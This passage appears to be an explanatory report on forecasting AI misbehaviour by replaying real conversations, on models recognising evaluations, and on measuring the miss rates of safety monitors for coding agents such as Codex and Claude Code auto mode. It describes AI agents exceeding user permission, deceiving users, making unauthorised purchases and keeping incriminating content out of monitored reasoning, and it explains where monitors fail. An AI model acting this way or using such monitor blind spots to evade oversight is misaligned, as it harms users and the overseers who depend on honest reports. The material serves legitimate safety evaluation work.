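Correcting GPT-5.4's forecasts by the replay's error on GPT-5.2 helps in some cases. For harassment, the replay gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 56. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast by the same factor raises it from 37 to 54, much closer to the real 63. For sexual content, the same method would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the real 110.

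Validation has also been hard to keep up. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

### Whether models recognise a replay

Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that give sandbox tests away. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In replayed conversations, the model also reasoned about being tested or monitored at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

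GPT-5.2 wrote both the original and the replayed replies, so this comparison does not show whether a new model notices that an older model wrote the earlier replies in a conversation. It also covers chat, where the model mostly needs text. Replaying a coding agent's work is harder, because the new model may issue a command that the original agent did not, and the record then contains no response to it. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

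Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had four aids:

- the original record, so that an identical command could get the identical response
- a copy of the program code from the time of the task, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
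- read-only access to network services

A second model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. Ahlqvist and colleagues improved fully synthetic tests, but these stayed far below 50%, although their judges compared unrelated records, which probably made the synthetic ones easier to spot. The 49.5% figure also calls for some caution because the simulator's developers had repeatedly revised it against this same judge.

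OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, in which the judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so part of the difference may reflect how readily Astra mentions tests. Even so, replaying real tasks does not remove evaluation awareness in coding agents.

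### Replays with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outside auditors need a substitute. The team tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older ChatGPT models, and replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

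Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. An auditor could therefore detect a large change in a common kind of misbehaviour but would often misjudge a small one. The result may not hold for coding agents or for other companies' models, since WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations.

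### What the replay leaves out

Each replay covers a single turn, so all the earlier actions are the old model's. Even if the new agent would have deleted a folder in its second turn, a replay of the tenth turn starts with the folder intact. The user also cannot react to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the chat forecasts, but early mistakes have more opportunity to compound in long agent tasks.

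The chat study excluded business customers, software that calls the model directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The forecasts apply to the remaining conversations. Old conversations also contain no requests for abilities that only the new model has.

Tests based on samples of real usage can't reliably detect very rare events, and OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers still need sandboxes and deliberate attacks to look for such failures.

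### Errors in the graders

The graders are detectors with misses and false alarms of their own. If a share π of replies contains misbehaviour, the rate that the graders measure is

measured rate = π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate

Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies are deceptive, the grader detects 80% of them, and it wrongly flags 10 in 100,000 honest replies. The measured rate is 8 + 10 = 18 per 100,000, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

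Using the same grader before and after release removes only errors that are the same in both settings, and it cannot reveal that the grader fails equally in both. Suppose the next model deceives users twice as often but hides it better, so that the grader detects only 40% of cases. The measured rate is again 8 + 10 = 18. The forecast matches the rate measured after release, so nobody notices that deception has doubled.

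This could happen because the graders for deceptive behaviour read the model's reasoning, and according to OpenAI, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. In the Codex replay, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious alarms for Astra and 73 for Sol, a reduction of 53% (95% confidence interval roughly 30% to 69%). If the monitor were half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models could be almost equally dangerous. Astra also did better in simulated office work, where it caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. Weaker detection may therefore explain part of the difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

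To separate these explanations, people would have to label a random sample of each model's replies, including ones the grader passed. The formula could then use separate grader detection and false alarm rates for each model.

### Monitors measured on real coding work

The Codex monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means that an action is part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's interests. OpenAI reports that level 4 has only come up in false alarms and synthetic tests. Without a confirmed real case, nobody can measure what share of such cases the monitor would catch. OpenAI nevertheless relies on such monitoring more widely now, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced an extension to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

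For less severe actions, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates on real and synthetic cases side by side. In auto mode, a monitor, rather than the user, decides whether Claude Code may run a command. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. A quick first check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first one blocked.

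| Test cases | Number | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real commands and other tool calls by employees' agents | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | – |
| Synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |

The monitor missed real cases three times as often as synthetic ones. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%, but even the lower end is above the synthetic figure. The two sets also contain different kinds of action. In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not clearly allowed it to overwrite the shared history. It is much clearer that a user has not agreed to an agent secretly sending passwords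 to a stranger, so a synthetic test made of such cases does not test for the monitor's main weakness.

The false alarm rate applies to single tool calls, so a task with 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. Each one does little harm because the agent can try again, whereas a car that makes an emergency stop on a motorway cannot. When the monitor blocks a call, it prompts the agent to look for a safer way, and it hands over to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

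An outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a far higher miss rate using 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine system maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a program. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the monitor missed 81% of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 20% of the 111 acceptable ones. One reason for the misses is that auto mode lets agents edit files within a project without consulting the monitor. But the monitor also missed 70% of the excessive actions that did reach it. A language model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and another judge might label the ambiguous cases differently.

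None of these miss rates applies to all real use. The overall miss rate depends on how often each kind of case occurs, as in the exposure formula for driving hazards, and nobody has published those frequencies for coding agents.

### Comparing the monitor with a human

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) instead compares the monitor with the user it replaces. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, during which the text of one permission request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered more than 50 requests rejected only about 5%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because a mistake in the test environment would not have damaged anything of their own.

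Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison uses real consequences, but users chose the mode themselves, possibly according to the task. Both groups also exclude sessions whose harm the safety systems failed to detect.

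In a third test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the monitor, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in real use, since the attacks were designed to get past the monitor.

### Estimating misses that nobody has labelled

False alarms are easy to count because someone can review every alarm, but misses are harder to count because they are among the actions that raised none. Suppose an agent performs a million actions, and reviewers confirm that 400 of the monitor's alarms were justified. They then check 3,000 random actions that raised no alarm and find nothing dangerous. By the zero-miss bound, up to 0.1% of the unflagged actions, or about 1,000, could still be dangerous. The monitor may therefore have missed up to 1,000 of 1,400 dangerous actions,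 or 71%. Showing that it missed no more than 20% would take about 30,000 checks that all find nothing dangerous.

Reviewers can save effort by checking a larger share of the suspicious actions than of the rest. Suppose the monitor missed 100 dangerous actions, and a second model ranks all unflagged actions by how suspicious they look, placing 80 of the 100 in the top 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 from that group would contain about 16 dangerous actions. Multiplying by five, because reviewers checked a fifth of the group, gives an estimate of 80, with a standard error of about 18. A random sample of 2,000 from all unflagged actions would usually contain none. OpenAI describes a related tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluation.

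The ranking helps little in estimating misses among the other 985,600 or so actions. If reviewers check 3,000 of them and find no misses, the group could still contain almost 1,000. Ranking therefore gives a good estimate of the misses that the second model can recognise, but only a loose upper limit on the number of other misses.

Another approach estimates the monitor's detection rate from a separate source of dangerous cases, such as user complaints. If users report 50 dangerous actions and the monitor flagged 40 of them, the estimated rate is 80%. With 400 confirmed alarms, the estimated total is 400 / 0.8 = 500 dangerous actions, of which the monitor missed about 100. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and checking how many of the next catch are marked.

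The calculation assumes that users are as likely to notice the actions the monitor missed as the ones it caught. If another 200 dangerous actions were too subtle for both the users and the monitor to notice, the true detection rate would be 400/700, or 57%. Anthropic's 52 real cases raise the same concern, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the monitor, which is another reason to suspect its miss rate on new cases is above 17%.

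Planting dangerous actions in real records, as Apollo Research did, avoids the search for unlabelled cases, but the measured miss rate applies only to the planted actions. Developers can check how realistic those actions are by comparing the monitor's scores on them with its scores on real cases of the same kind. If the real cases score closer to the alarm threshold, the planted ones are too easy to detect and the measured miss rate is too low.
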